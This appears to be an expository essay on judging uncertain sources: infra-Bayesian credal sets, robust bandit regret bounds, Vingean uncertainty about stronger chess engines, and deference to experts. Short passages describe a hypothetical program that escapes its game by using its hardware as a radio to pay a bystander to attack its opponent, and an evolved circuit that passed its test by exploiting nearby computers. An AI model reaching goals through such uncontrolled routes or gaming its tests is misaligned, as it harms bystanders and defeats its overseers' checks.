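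Regret is also harder to control when the evaluator sees only the result of the action it took. An evaluator that accepts a piece of advice doesn't learn what would have happened if it had rejected it, whereas it can score every hypothesis on the same coin flip. The best achievable regret then grows with the square root of the number of available actions, instead of the square root of that number's logarithm. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call the situation "hopeless" when a finite class of strategies is large. They add that when actions have lasting effects, competing with the best strategy in a class usually takes too much data.

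### Credal sets

Kosoy's alternative starts by representing what the evaluator doesn't know as a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. For each option, the evaluator finds the lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set. It then chooses the option for which this lowest value is highest.

Daniel Ellsberg's urns show how reasoning with a credal set, a set of probability distributions, differs from ordinary probability. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people value a bet that pays $100 on either colour from the known urn above the same bet on the unknown urn. No single distribution explains this, because under any distribution the red and black bets on each urn are worth $100 in total. If the credal set allows any chance of red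 from the unknown urn between 40% and 60%, each bet on that urn has a worst-case expected value of $40, compared with $50 for each bet on the known urn.

The rule sometimes favours acting at random. Flipping a fair coin to choose a colour gives a 50% chance of winning on the unknown urn whatever it contains, so the worst-case expected payoff rises from $40 to $50. Mathematically, the evaluator is playing a game against an opponent who picks the distribution. Kosoy stresses that the opponent need not exist. It represents caution about "Knightian" uncertainty, to which the evaluator can't assign probabilities.

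Sometimes the opponent does exist. Suppose two yes-or-no questions, A and B, have independent answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. A powerful predictor called Omega asks the evaluator one of them. The evaluator may bet on yes or no, or decline to bet. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

A Bayesian evaluator has a joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question, and it assumes that its own bet affects neither. Whatever that distribution is, yes or no must have a probability of at least 1/2 once Omega has asked, so the evaluator expects to gain at least 0.05 and accepts. But Omega knows the answers and can predict how the evaluator would bet on each question. If the evaluator would get either one wrong, Omega asks that one. The evaluator wins only if it would be right about both, which has a probability of 1/4, so its true expected payoff is

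1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475

An evaluator's credal set can include every way Omega's choice might depend on the answers. In one distribution in the set, Omega asks A whenever the answer to A is no, and B whenever only B's answer is no. Betting yes on both questions has an expected payoff of −0.475 under that distribution, and every other pair of bets has a similar worst case. Declining pays 0, so the evaluator declines.

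A Bayesian would also decline the bet if it thought there was more than about a 9.5% chance that Omega was picking questions to defeat it, because it would then expect to lose. But it would have to drop the assumption that its bet tells it nothing about the question, and assign a probability to Omega's intentions. The evaluator with the credal set doesn't need that probability. If it has a coin that Omega can't predict, it can do better than declining. Betting according to the coin wins half the time whichever question Omega asks, for an expected gain of 0.05.

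### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and collaborators developed, each hypothesis is a credal set, so it can be precise about one aspect of the source and leave the rest open.

In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains why this matters, using a sequence whose even positions follow a pattern that the evaluator can learn and whose odd positions do not. A Bayesian that is wrong about the odd positions may also fail to learn the even ones. For example, suppose a source prints heads at every odd position and flips a coin with a 70% chance of heads at every even position. The evaluator has two hypotheses, with equal priors:

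- heads has a 70% chance at even positions and 50% at odd ones;
- heads has a 50% chance at even positions and 90% at odd ones.

After 40 flips, with 14 heads at the 20 even positions, the odds are about 24,600 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that is wrong about the even positions, because it predicted the odd ones much better. The odd flips would cancel out if the class paired every hypothesis about the even positions with every hypothesis about the odd ones, and the priors for the two were independent. A partial hypothesis, "70% heads at even positions, anything at odd ones", avoids the problem without listing the combinations.

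Kosoy gives a more practical example in which a program sets a town's traffic lights each day. One road leads from the houses to the beach, another leads from the houses to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Under the hypotheses, the average number of trips on the crossing road is fixed, and so is the average total of trips to the beach and the cinema. The hypotheses don't specify how people divide their trips between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The program can learn the two averages but must be ready for any division.

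The general problem is the robust bandit, in which "bandit" refers to slot machines with unknown payoffs. Each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every action x. In each round the learner picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution in the true hypothesis's credal set for that action, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. The value of a hypothesis is the best expected payoff that someone who knew it could guarantee:

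V = max over x of (min over P in h(x) of the expected payoff)

The learner's regret after T rounds is T × V for the true hypothesis, minus the learner's expected total payoff. This regret is still meaningful when the source reacts to the learner, because the guarantee already allows for every reaction the hypothesis permits. The guaranteed value is also easier to match than the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy (2025) note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that in some problems with lasting effects, regret against the best action in hindsight has to grow exponentially with the length of each episode, while regret against the guaranteed value does not.

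A learner with low regret can do better than the worst case when the source is more favorable. Several partial hypotheses can be true of the same source. If "at least 30% heads" and "at least 60% heads" are both true and both in the class, the learner's average payoff eventually matches the better of the two guarantees.

### Regret bounds and computing time

Kosoy's thesis proved that for hypotheses built from linear equations, as in the traffic example, regret grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to much more general classes, including tasks that unfold over several steps. Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret to grow as a power of T with an exponent below 1. However, their algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation, a serious drawback for a bounded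 evaluator.

Kosoy and Pathak found a case in which computation is manageable. The actions form a ball (a solid sphere in any number of dimensions), the possible outcomes form another, the payoff is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the action to the average outcome. Their simpler algorithm repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of actions and average outcomes it has found to be possible. For each block, it picks either the action with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid or an action for which the ellipsoid contains no outcome, to learn about it. If the combination of the block's action and average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

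Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only a logarithmic number can occur. In every full block without an enlargement, the payoff is nearly as good as the true hypothesis guarantees. The learner may never identify the true hypothesis, because the adversary may never use some of the freedom that the hypothesis allows, but the learner doesn't need to know about freedom the adversary never uses.

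The regret of this algorithm over T rounds grows like T^(2/3). A second version ends a block as soon as the outcomes look wrong and achieves √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the regret over 10,000 rounds falls from about 464 to 100. Kosoy and Pathak credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with this improvement. Both versions run in polynomial time.

Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list), make the problem NP-hard. No polynomial-time method then exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In these cases, even finding the best action for a hypothesis that the learner knows to be true is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding that action is easy but learning the hypothesis is still hard. Partial hypotheses relax the demand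 for a true and complete description, but the evaluator may still be unable to compute what they imply.

### The price of caution

Choosing by the worst case can waste good opportunities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss with a small working agent. The agent chooses repeatedly between two options, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the option with the higher probability of reward also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which option is which, but not to whether the world is risky.

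| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Share of runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent's median regret is 39.6, about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The two options differ by 0.4 per choice, so this equals the loss from taking the worse option 99 times. It is still far less than the wrongly confident Bayesian loses in mostly risky worlds. But the comparison covers only priors of 1% and 99%, and a Bayesian that was unsure might also have avoided the trap.

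In another of their experiments, one option pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second option, which guarantees 0.4 on average, even if the first pays more often round after round. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could be making the first option look attractive to exploit a switch. If there is no adversary, the agent never benefits from an obvious pattern. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would choose the second option too.

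How cautious the evaluator is depends on how it combines credal sets with ordinary probabilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that "anything could happen", including a disaster that makes all its choices worthless. That possibility lowers the value of every option by 5%, so the best option stays the best. If the evaluator instead includes the disaster in a single credal set without assigning it a probability, it judges every option by that disaster alone, and all the options come out equally worthless.

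### Sets that never narrow

A credal set can also be too wide for the evaluator to learn from evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls this belief inertia. Suppose the evaluator considers two hypotheses, a fair coin and "alternate, starting with heads", and its credal set contains every prior for alternation from 0 to 1. After 20 alternating flips, updating by Bayes's rule moves nearly all of these priors towards alternation. But every posterior between 0 and 1 can be reached from some prior in the set, so the set still covers the whole range. Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* uses this to argue against spreading one's belief over the entire interval when one has no evidence.

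Excluding the extremes solves the problem in this example. If the priors range from 1% to 99%, then after 20 alternating flips every posterior is above 99.99%. But with a lower limit of one in a million, the same flips raise the lowest posterior to only 51%. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a single prior, but it does have to choose the limits of the set, which determine how much evidence will persuade it. Another proposal is to discard any prior that gave the evidence an extremely low probability, though nobody has fully worked out the details.

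### Plans that fall apart after an observation

Updating every member of the set separately can lead the evaluator to abandon a good plan. The encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher Roger White. Someone takes a statement about which the evaluator knows nothing, along with its denial, and writes whichever is true on the heads side of a fair coin and whichever is false on the tails side, then hides which side is heads. The coin lands with the statement facing up, so it has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. The evaluator's probability for heads was exactly 1/2 before it looked, and now it is anything from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up.

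Suppose the evaluator can take a bet that wins 1.1 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Before looking, it expects to gain 0.05 under every distribution in its set, so it plans to bet. After looking, the worst case is a certain loss of 1, so it declines. It knew in advance that it would decline whichever way the coin landed, and it would have done better not to look.

Infra-Bayesianism repairs this with a different update rule. When an observation rules out part of what might have happened, the evaluator keeps a record of what its plan would have earned there. Let x be the probability that the statement is true. The plan was to bet on heads either way. Had the denial landed facing up, the bet would have contributed 1.1(1−x)/2 − x/2 to the plan's expected payoff, and the evaluator adds this amount, called the offset, to the value of whatever it does now:

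- Betting contributes 1.1x/2 − (1−x)/2. With the offset, the total is 0.05 for every x.
- Declining contributes nothing, so the total is the offset alone, which falls to −0.5 when x is 1.

The evaluator therefore bets, as it planned to. In Filan's interview, Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already studied an equivalent rule in a different mathematical form. However, the repair makes the evaluator's updated belief depend on its goals and on events that didn't happen, so the belief no longer describes only the source.

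The philosopher Adam Elga raised a related objection in 2010. Someone offers two bets on a coin of unknown bias, one after the other. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taken separately, each has a worst case of −10, so a cautious evaluator refuses both. Together they guarantee a profit of 5. An evaluator that knows both bets are coming can plan to accept them, but one that doesn't know about the second will refuse the first.

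### When every partial description is false

The regret bounds for robust bandits still assume that at least one hypothesis in the class is true. Appel and Kosoy describe this assumption as "much weaker and more realistic" than the usual one, since a hypothesis needs to be right only about what it specifies. But it can still fail, as it does in the traffic example if people respond to long red lights by staying at home. The average number of leisure trips then isn't fixed, so none of the hypotheses is true.

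The evaluator can always add a hypothesis that allows every distribution for every action. This hypothesis is certain to be true, but it guarantees only the value of the worst possible outcome. Hypotheses between this one and a complete description rule out more distributions but are less likely to be true. For example, "Each flip at an even position is the opposite of the flip before it" is true of the alternating machine and of many less regular sources, and it gives the evaluator a sure bet on half the flips. It is false of the machine that doubles the length of each run.

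The evaluator therefore still needs tests of fit. It can bet against a credal set just as it can bet against a class, if the bet is fair or unfavourable under every distribution in the set. The less a hypothesis constrains the outcomes, the fewer such bets exist. For example, if a hypothesis places no constraint on the odd positions, no sequence of heads at those positions can count against it.

### Expecting to fail

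Even a Bayesian evaluator whose hypothesis class is wrong expects to learn the truth. Gordon Belot objected to Bayesianism on these grounds in 2013. *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson 2016) explains the objection with an evaluator that observes an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and estimates the probability that the sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block forever. The evaluator succeeds if this probability eventually stays on the correct side of 1/2.

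A reasonable evaluator should be open-minded, meaning that whatever it has seen, some continuation would raise its probability for a pattern above 1/2 and another would lower it below 1/2. It will then fail on a sequence that repeats a block until the evaluator believes in the pattern, breaks the pattern until it stops believing, and continues like this forever. Belot proved that for any open-minded prior, the sequences on which it succeeds form a "meagre" set, which is very small in a topological sense. Yet an open-minded evaluator must assign probability 1 to its own success.

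A Bayesian can answer that a meagre set can still be probable. If a coin is fair, the sequences in which the share of heads settles at 1/2 form a meagre set with probability 1. The coin predictor likewise assigns probability 1 to the meagre set of sequences in which the share of heads settles at some value. That confidence can be misplaced, since the share never settles for the machine that doubles its runs.

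Weatherson replies that credal sets allow an evaluator to be both open-minded and modest. The construction begins with a basic prior that puts half its probability on a fair coin and spreads the other half over all the periodic sequences. It then lists sequences designed to keep this prior switching between answers forever. Each member of the credal set puts half its probability on the basic prior and half on sequences from the list. If the source prints a listed sequence, then at any stage the output has already ruled out the listed sequences to which some members gave probability. Those members behave like the basic prior, so the set as a whole never settles on an answer. Every member gives a probability of 1/2 to the source printing a listed sequence, so the evaluator considers itself at least as likely to fail as not.

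Each member of the set is still certain that it will succeed. Weatherson compares the set to a parliament, which can have powers that no single member could reasonably hold. The modesty is also easily lost, because once the source has repeated a block twice and started on it a third time, all the listed sequences are ruled out, the set shrinks to the basic prior, and the evaluator is again sure of success. Weatherson grants that nobody should hold these beliefs, which allow only for a fair coin. They prove only that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible. An evaluator will need a better construction to be modest about many questions at once.

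### Declining to answer

An evaluator that may be wrong about everything can still benefit from an option whose loss it knows. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) mentions a simple case in which a learner incurs a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one, and a fixed γ below 0.5 for abstaining. Guessing at random between two answers gives an average loss of 0.5, so abstaining would never make sense if its loss were higher. The best policy is to answer only when the probability of being wrong is below γ. With a credal set, the evaluator answers only when the highest probability of being wrong across the set is below γ.

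If abstaining carries a loss of 0.2, the coin predictor should answer only when it assigns an outcome a probability of at least 80%. On the alternating machine, it never does, so it always abstains. If it always answered, it would be wrong on about three-quarters of the flips. After each head, heads are in the majority, so it would guess heads and the machine would print tails. After each tail, the counts are equal and it would have to guess at random. Abstaining reduces its average loss from 0.75 to 0.2, even though its model of the source is wrong.

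Researchers call this selective prediction, and they judge it by the share of cases the evaluator answers and its error rate on those cases. The error rate alone can mislead. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, abstaining counts as a loss of 0.4, and the source is the machine that doubles its runs. If the coin predictor answers every time, it is wrong on a third of the flips. If it answers only when it is at least 60% sure, it answers 44% of the flips and is wrong on a quarter of those. But it would have been right on 60% of the flips it skipped, so its average loss is the same as before. Its wrong answers also come consecutively at the start of each run.

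Some learners, which computer scientists describe as programs that "know what they know", are guaranteed never to give a wrong answer. Suppose every hypothesis makes definite predictions and one of them is true. The evaluator answers when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it returns "I don't know", observes the output and discards the hypotheses that got it wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so an evaluator that starts with N hypotheses returns it at most N − 1 times.

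The promise depends on the true hypothesis being in the class. Suppose the class contains four hypotheses: always heads, always tails, alternating from heads, and alternating from tails. The source repeats heads, heads, tails, tails. The evaluator says "I don't know" before each of the first two flips, after which only "always heads" remains. It then confidently predicts heads for the third flip and is wrong, so agreement among the remaining hypotheses doesn't show that their prediction is right. Kosoy and Pathak point to work in which the hypotheses themselves can make no prediction for some inputs, so a hypothesis needs to be right only where it makes one.

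Declining can also keep the evaluator from getting the evidence that would make declining unnecessary. A doctor who never prescribes a recommended drug doesn't find out how the patient would have responded to it, whereas a person who rejects every investment tip still sees what the shares do next.

To decide when to decline, an evaluator needs to know how often it or the source is wrong, and the obvious guide is past performance. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the claims it gives a 90% probability turn out to be true. Calibration describes an average over past cases. The coin predictor is almost perfectly calibrated on the alternating machine because it keeps giving heads a probability of about 1/2, and half the flips are heads.

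An average can also hide differences that matter later. Suppose a source has made 1,000 claims, each with 90% confidence. It was right on 891 of 900 claims about arithmetic and 10 of 100 about medicine. Overall, 90.1% of its claims were right, so it looks calibrated. If its next claims are all about medicine, an evaluator that relies on the overall average will accept claims that are wrong nine times out of ten.

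Standard guarantees in machine learning assume that past and future cases come from the same unknown distribution, but in practice they often don't. To address this, *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring a credal set from several sets of training data, and proves error bounds for learners that use one. In the example, separate records for arithmetic and medicine would give the evaluator an accuracy range of 10% to 99%, which covers any future mixture of the two. An evaluator that planned for the worst case would decline until it knew the subject of the claim. The range doesn't cover claims about law, where the source's accuracy could be below 10%.

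## Learning from a source whose skill is known but whose choices are not

An evaluator can learn something useful about a source from its record of past accuracy, without knowing how the source works. In 1997, for example, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. An amateur playing Deep Blue could not have predicted its moves, but could have predicted with great confidence that it would win.

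### Vinge's principle

In domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. This is how Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, states an idea named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Suppose the evaluator can predict the engine's move in every position.
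2. The evaluator can then play chess by making the move it predicts the engine would make.
3. It therefore plays at least as well as the engine.
4. But the engine is the better player, so the evaluator cannot predict its move in every position.

The argument shows only that the evaluator must fail to predict some of the engine's moves. A beginner can often guess what the engine will do when it has only one legal move or can safely recapture a queen. But the beginner can lose a game by failing to predict just a few moves.

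The second step assumes that the evaluator can predict moves in time to use them. One reader of the article objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program on paper. But Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need over 500 years to reproduce three minutes of its search. The principle therefore compares what the two parties can do with the resources they have, and Arbital adds the condition "without machine aid". An evaluator with its own copy of Deep Blue could predict the moves, but it could also use the copy to play just as well.

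The fourth step fails in simple games. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can always force at least a draw, so no opponent can beat them, however intelligent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that this holds only if the opponent can do nothing but play. A program that used some of its transistors as a radio to reach the internet could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player.

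The principle also doesn't work in reverse, because a source can be unpredictable without being skilled. A random number generator is one example. Another is a program that surprises people by searching parts of a problem they rarely consider, even though it is less competent overall.

### Predicting the result without the steps

As an evaluator becomes more convinced of an engine's strength, it becomes less confident about the next move and more confident about the result. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, and you would predict the same if the friend lived in another part of the city.

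Yudkowsky also asks what it means for a weak player to believe that Kasparov is better than another grandmaster. The weak player can guess either grandmaster's next move only by picking the best move they can find, so their forecasts for the two are identical in every position. The belief changes only their forecast of who wins.

That forecast is easy to test. Suppose one hypothesis gives the source a 99% chance of beating the evaluator in each game, another gives it 50%, and there are no draws. If the source wins the first 20 games, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis increase by a factor of about 858,000. The evaluator needs no model of how the source chooses its moves. Like the partial hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism, the hypothesis "it plays to win and is much better than I am" can be true without specifying most of the source's behaviour.

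### RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to separate knowledge of the moves from knowledge of the result. In each position, the evaluator gives a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities.

If the evaluator gave a move a 5% probability, then as far as it can tell, both players had a 5% chance of making it. Seeing the move therefore multiplies the odds between the two players by 0.05/0.05, or 1, so no move can help the evaluator work out which player it faces. Yet it expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

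A simplified game shows how this is possible even though the moves in a chess game determine the result. Suppose that on each of 40 turns the source has two moves that look equally good to the evaluator, but one is a mistake whose consequences appear later. Deep Blue always avoids the mistake. The evaluator can't tell which move is the mistake, so it gives each a probability of 1/2. RandomBlue therefore chooses by coin flip and makes about 20 mistakes in a game. Its chance of making none is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion.

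The evaluator assigns any particular list of 40 moves the same probability whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue is playing. But only Deep Blue's moves depend on facts about chess that the evaluator hasn't worked out. With unlimited computing power, the evaluator would know which moves were mistakes and would predict Deep Blue perfectly. A RandomBlue built from those predictions would play exactly like Deep Blue, so there would be no difference between the players left to explain.

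Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs. *Belief and Incompleteness* illustrates how odd this is with two chess programs about to play each other. Both know the rules, so they conclude that they must already know whether White can force a win and that there is no reason to play. A real evaluator doesn't know all the consequences of the rules, so it can learn from the result even after seeing every move. If it gave Deep Blue a 99% chance of winning and RandomBlue a 1% chance, a win multiplies the odds that the source is Deep Blue rather than RandomBlue by 99.

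### What a surprising move is worth

The same move can raise or lower an evaluator's estimate of a position, depending on who chose it. Suppose the source has nine ordinary moves, each of which gives it a 50% chance of winning, and one queen sacrifice. The evaluator thinks there is a 95% chance that the sacrifice is a blunder, which would leave the source with a 5% chance of winning. Otherwise, the sacrifice gives the source a 90% chance. Averaging over both cases, the evaluator estimates that the source would have about a 9% chance of winning after the sacrifice.

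Deep Blue can tell whether sacrificing the queen is brilliant and does it only if it is, so the evaluator expects the sacrifice with 5% probability. To isolate the effect of this choice, suppose that RandomBlue may replace Deep Blue for a single move, after which Deep Blue resumes play. RandomBlue also sacrifices the queen 5% of the time, but regardless of whether the move is good.

| Who chooses the move | Source's chance of winning before the move | After the queen sacrifice |
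|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 52% | 90% |
| RandomBlue | 48% | 9% |

Deep Blue's choice shows that the sacrifice is better than every alternative, including moves the evaluator had rated much higher. The evaluator keeps its low rating of the sacrifice when RandomBlue plays it, because RandomBlue's choice carries no information about the move's quality.

This reasoning fails if the move is surprising enough, because strong players also malfunction. Suppose that on any turn Deep Blue has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it choose among the ten moves at random. The sacrifice still raises the evaluator's estimate to about 88%, because insight is still much more likely than a fault to explain it. But if the evaluator had given the sacrifice only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being brilliant, a fault would be about ten times more likely than insight, and its estimate would fall to about 13%.

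In one game of the 1997 match against Kasparov, a bug made Deep Blue play an "instantly losing move" with its rook, according to the book *Behind Deep Blue*, as quoted in the forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* An observer who assumed the move was part of a deep plan would have been wrong. How far an evaluator should trust a surprising choice therefore depends on how often the source fails, as well as on how strong it usually is.

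### What the evaluator must know about the source

To predict that your friend will get you to the airport, you need to know that they want you to catch the flight, can plan a route and know the city. More generally, the evaluator needs to know the source's goal and have evidence of its skill. If the evaluator can't check a particular answer, it also needs a reason to think that the skill shown on other questions carries over to this one.

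If the evaluator is wrong about the source's goal, the source's skill makes it more dangerous. A driver who wants you to miss your flight will use their knowledge of the city to make sure you do. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, uses "strategic expertise" for situations where experts may have biases or interests that differ from those of the people they advise. The listener often doesn't know which experts have such biases or interests.

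Research on cancer drugs shows how large the effect might be. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) cites a comparison of published reports in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. If the non-profit studies were right and both groups examined similar drugs, about a third of the companies' favourable reports should have been unfavourable. The figures don't prove bias, because companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs, but they are a good reason not to assume that every favourable report comes from someone who only wants to find out the truth.

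A source can have impressive credentials without there being evidence of its skill. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than those of novices, or even than chance. Goldman mentions a similar critique of mental health professionals by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. The chess inference would fail for such experts, because a surprising judgement from someone without skill deserves no more weight than a move by RandomBlue.

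Skill shown in one setting may also not extend to another. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an evolutionary algorithm set to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed its test but would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

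Extending a record to questions the evaluator can't check is harder still, because a source that is always right and a source that is right only when someone can check produce identical records. If all the questions are checkable in principle, the evaluator can check a random sample that the source can't foresee. A source that is wrong 5% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 such checks. If some questions can never be checked, the evaluator must rely on an argument that the same method produces both the checkable and uncheckable answers. That argument is strong for eclipses, because the calculation that predicts next year's eclipse, which observers can confirm, also predicts one a century from now.

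### Plans that would not look promising

A chess player who sees a brilliant sacrifice can often understand it after following the next few moves. Other plans are harder to recognise as good. Someone in the tenth century who was asked how to cool a house might suggest building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even with the complete blueprint, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they wouldn't know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, or that electricity can drive a compressor.

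Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't foresee its strategies. The air conditioner is a case of strong uncontainability, because its design relies on facts that the observer doesn't know. Blueprints for a working air conditioner and a useless box of pipes look equally unpromising to the evaluator, so it has to judge the design by what it knows about the source. The source could also explain the missing physics, but it would then be supplying the hypothesis as well as the plan, which brings risks.

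The tenth-century observer can still switch the machine on and feel the cold air. Strong uncontainability therefore prevents the evaluator from judging a plan in advance, but not always from judging its results. This limit matters most when the plan can't be undone once tried, or when its results are as hard to interpret as the plan itself.

There are two main arguments that strong uncontainability is common. The first is that many domains are complicated and only partly understood. Human psychology is one example, and people have often found surprising ways to manipulate one another. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated twentieth-century technology, although they belonged to the same species as its inventors, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter.

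But people understand some domains well enough to set firm limits. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions precisely enough to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The apparent absence of alien visitors is weaker evidence that faster-than-light travel is impossible, because their absence would be harder to explain if undiscovered physics allowed such travel.

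The historical argument is weaker where knowledge has improved most. Modern chemists have a good theory of matter, which tenth-century alchemists lacked, but nobody has a comparable theory of persuasion. The evaluator should therefore estimate the risk separately for each domain. Even a well-understood problem, though, can have solutions outside its domain, as with the tic-tac-toe player and the bystander.

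### Adopting an expert's probabilities

When the evaluator raises its estimate after Deep Blue's sacrifice, it defers to a judgement it can't reproduce. Philosophers have studied deference mostly for sources that state their probabilities. The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed in 1988 that someone is an expert for you about a statement A if

P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x

Under this formula, an evaluator that learns the expert's probability adopts it as its own. The formula defines what an expert is, so the evaluator can't use it to identify experts.

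Bas van Fraassen's earlier reflection principle, proposed in 1984, applies the idea to your own future beliefs. Under this principle, if you learned that tomorrow you would give a claim A a probability of x, you should give it x today. Today's probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you are to have each one.

The coin predictor obeys this principle. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it gives heads a probability of 8/12. If the next flip is heads, the probability will rise to 9/13, and if it is tails, it will fall to 8/13. The weighted average is

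8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 8/12

The calculation uses only the predictor's own probabilities, so it would be the same if the flips came from the alternating machine. An evaluator can therefore trust its future beliefs as the principle requires even when its hypothesis class is false.

The principle has exceptions, because people's beliefs can get worse. Someone might know that, after taking a certain drug, they would be 99% sure they could fly. They should not believe this now. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, covers such cases with a single rule. Let P be your present beliefs and P′ your beliefs at some other time. Then

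P(A | those other beliefs are P′) = Q(A)

where Q is whichever of P and P′ you consider superior. You should defer to a better-informed future self and ignore a drugged one. The rule also applies to the past. If you have forgotten the date of a dentist's appointment, you should adopt yesterday's belief if you can find out what it was.

Spohn's rule is complete for single changes only if every change of belief is for the better or for the worse. He defends this assumption for one person over time by splitting mixed changes into steps, such as learning one thing and then forgetting another. He doesn't extend it to other people. Most of them know some things you don't and don't know some things you do, so they are neither better nor worse informed than you, and the rule doesn't cover them.

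An amateur and a chess engine both know the rules and can see the board, so neither has more evidence about who is winning. The engine's advantage is that it can work out more of the consequences. Some philosophers think that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational set of beliefs. Among perfectly rational people, an expert would then be someone with at least as much evidence. This would make comparisons easier, but it would miss the engine's advantage. Spohn explicitly restricts his principles to empirical statements, and thinks that his methods don't suit the formal sciences. An evaluator facing a source with more computing power most needs to defer on the questions that Spohn's theory doesn't cover.

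### A novice and two experts

Rules of deference also don't settle what to do when two apparent experts disagree. Goldman considers a novice who has no opinions on the subject that they trust enough to use in judging the experts, and not enough time or ability to become an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments that each expert gives;
- whether other experts agree;
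- how other experts rate the two, including through qualifications;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice because many of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman accepts this as evidence but warns that a quick, smooth performance may only reflect coaching.

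Agreement among experts is convincing only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose expert X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. X's support for a claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by 4. If a second expert, Y, also supports it, the combined factor is

[P(X agrees | true) / P(X agrees | false)] × [P(Y agrees | X agrees, true) / P(Y agrees | X agrees, false)]

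If Y is as reliable as X and independent of X, except that both respond to the truth, the second ratio is also 4 and the total is 16. If Y just repeats X, the second ratio is 1 and the total stays at 4, even if a thousand others repeat X too. The total also stays at 4 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to follow when X is right. If Y checks X's reasoning, always accepts true claims and catches half the false ones, the second ratio is 2 and the total is 8. The novice therefore has to know how the experts reached their views as well as how many experts there are.

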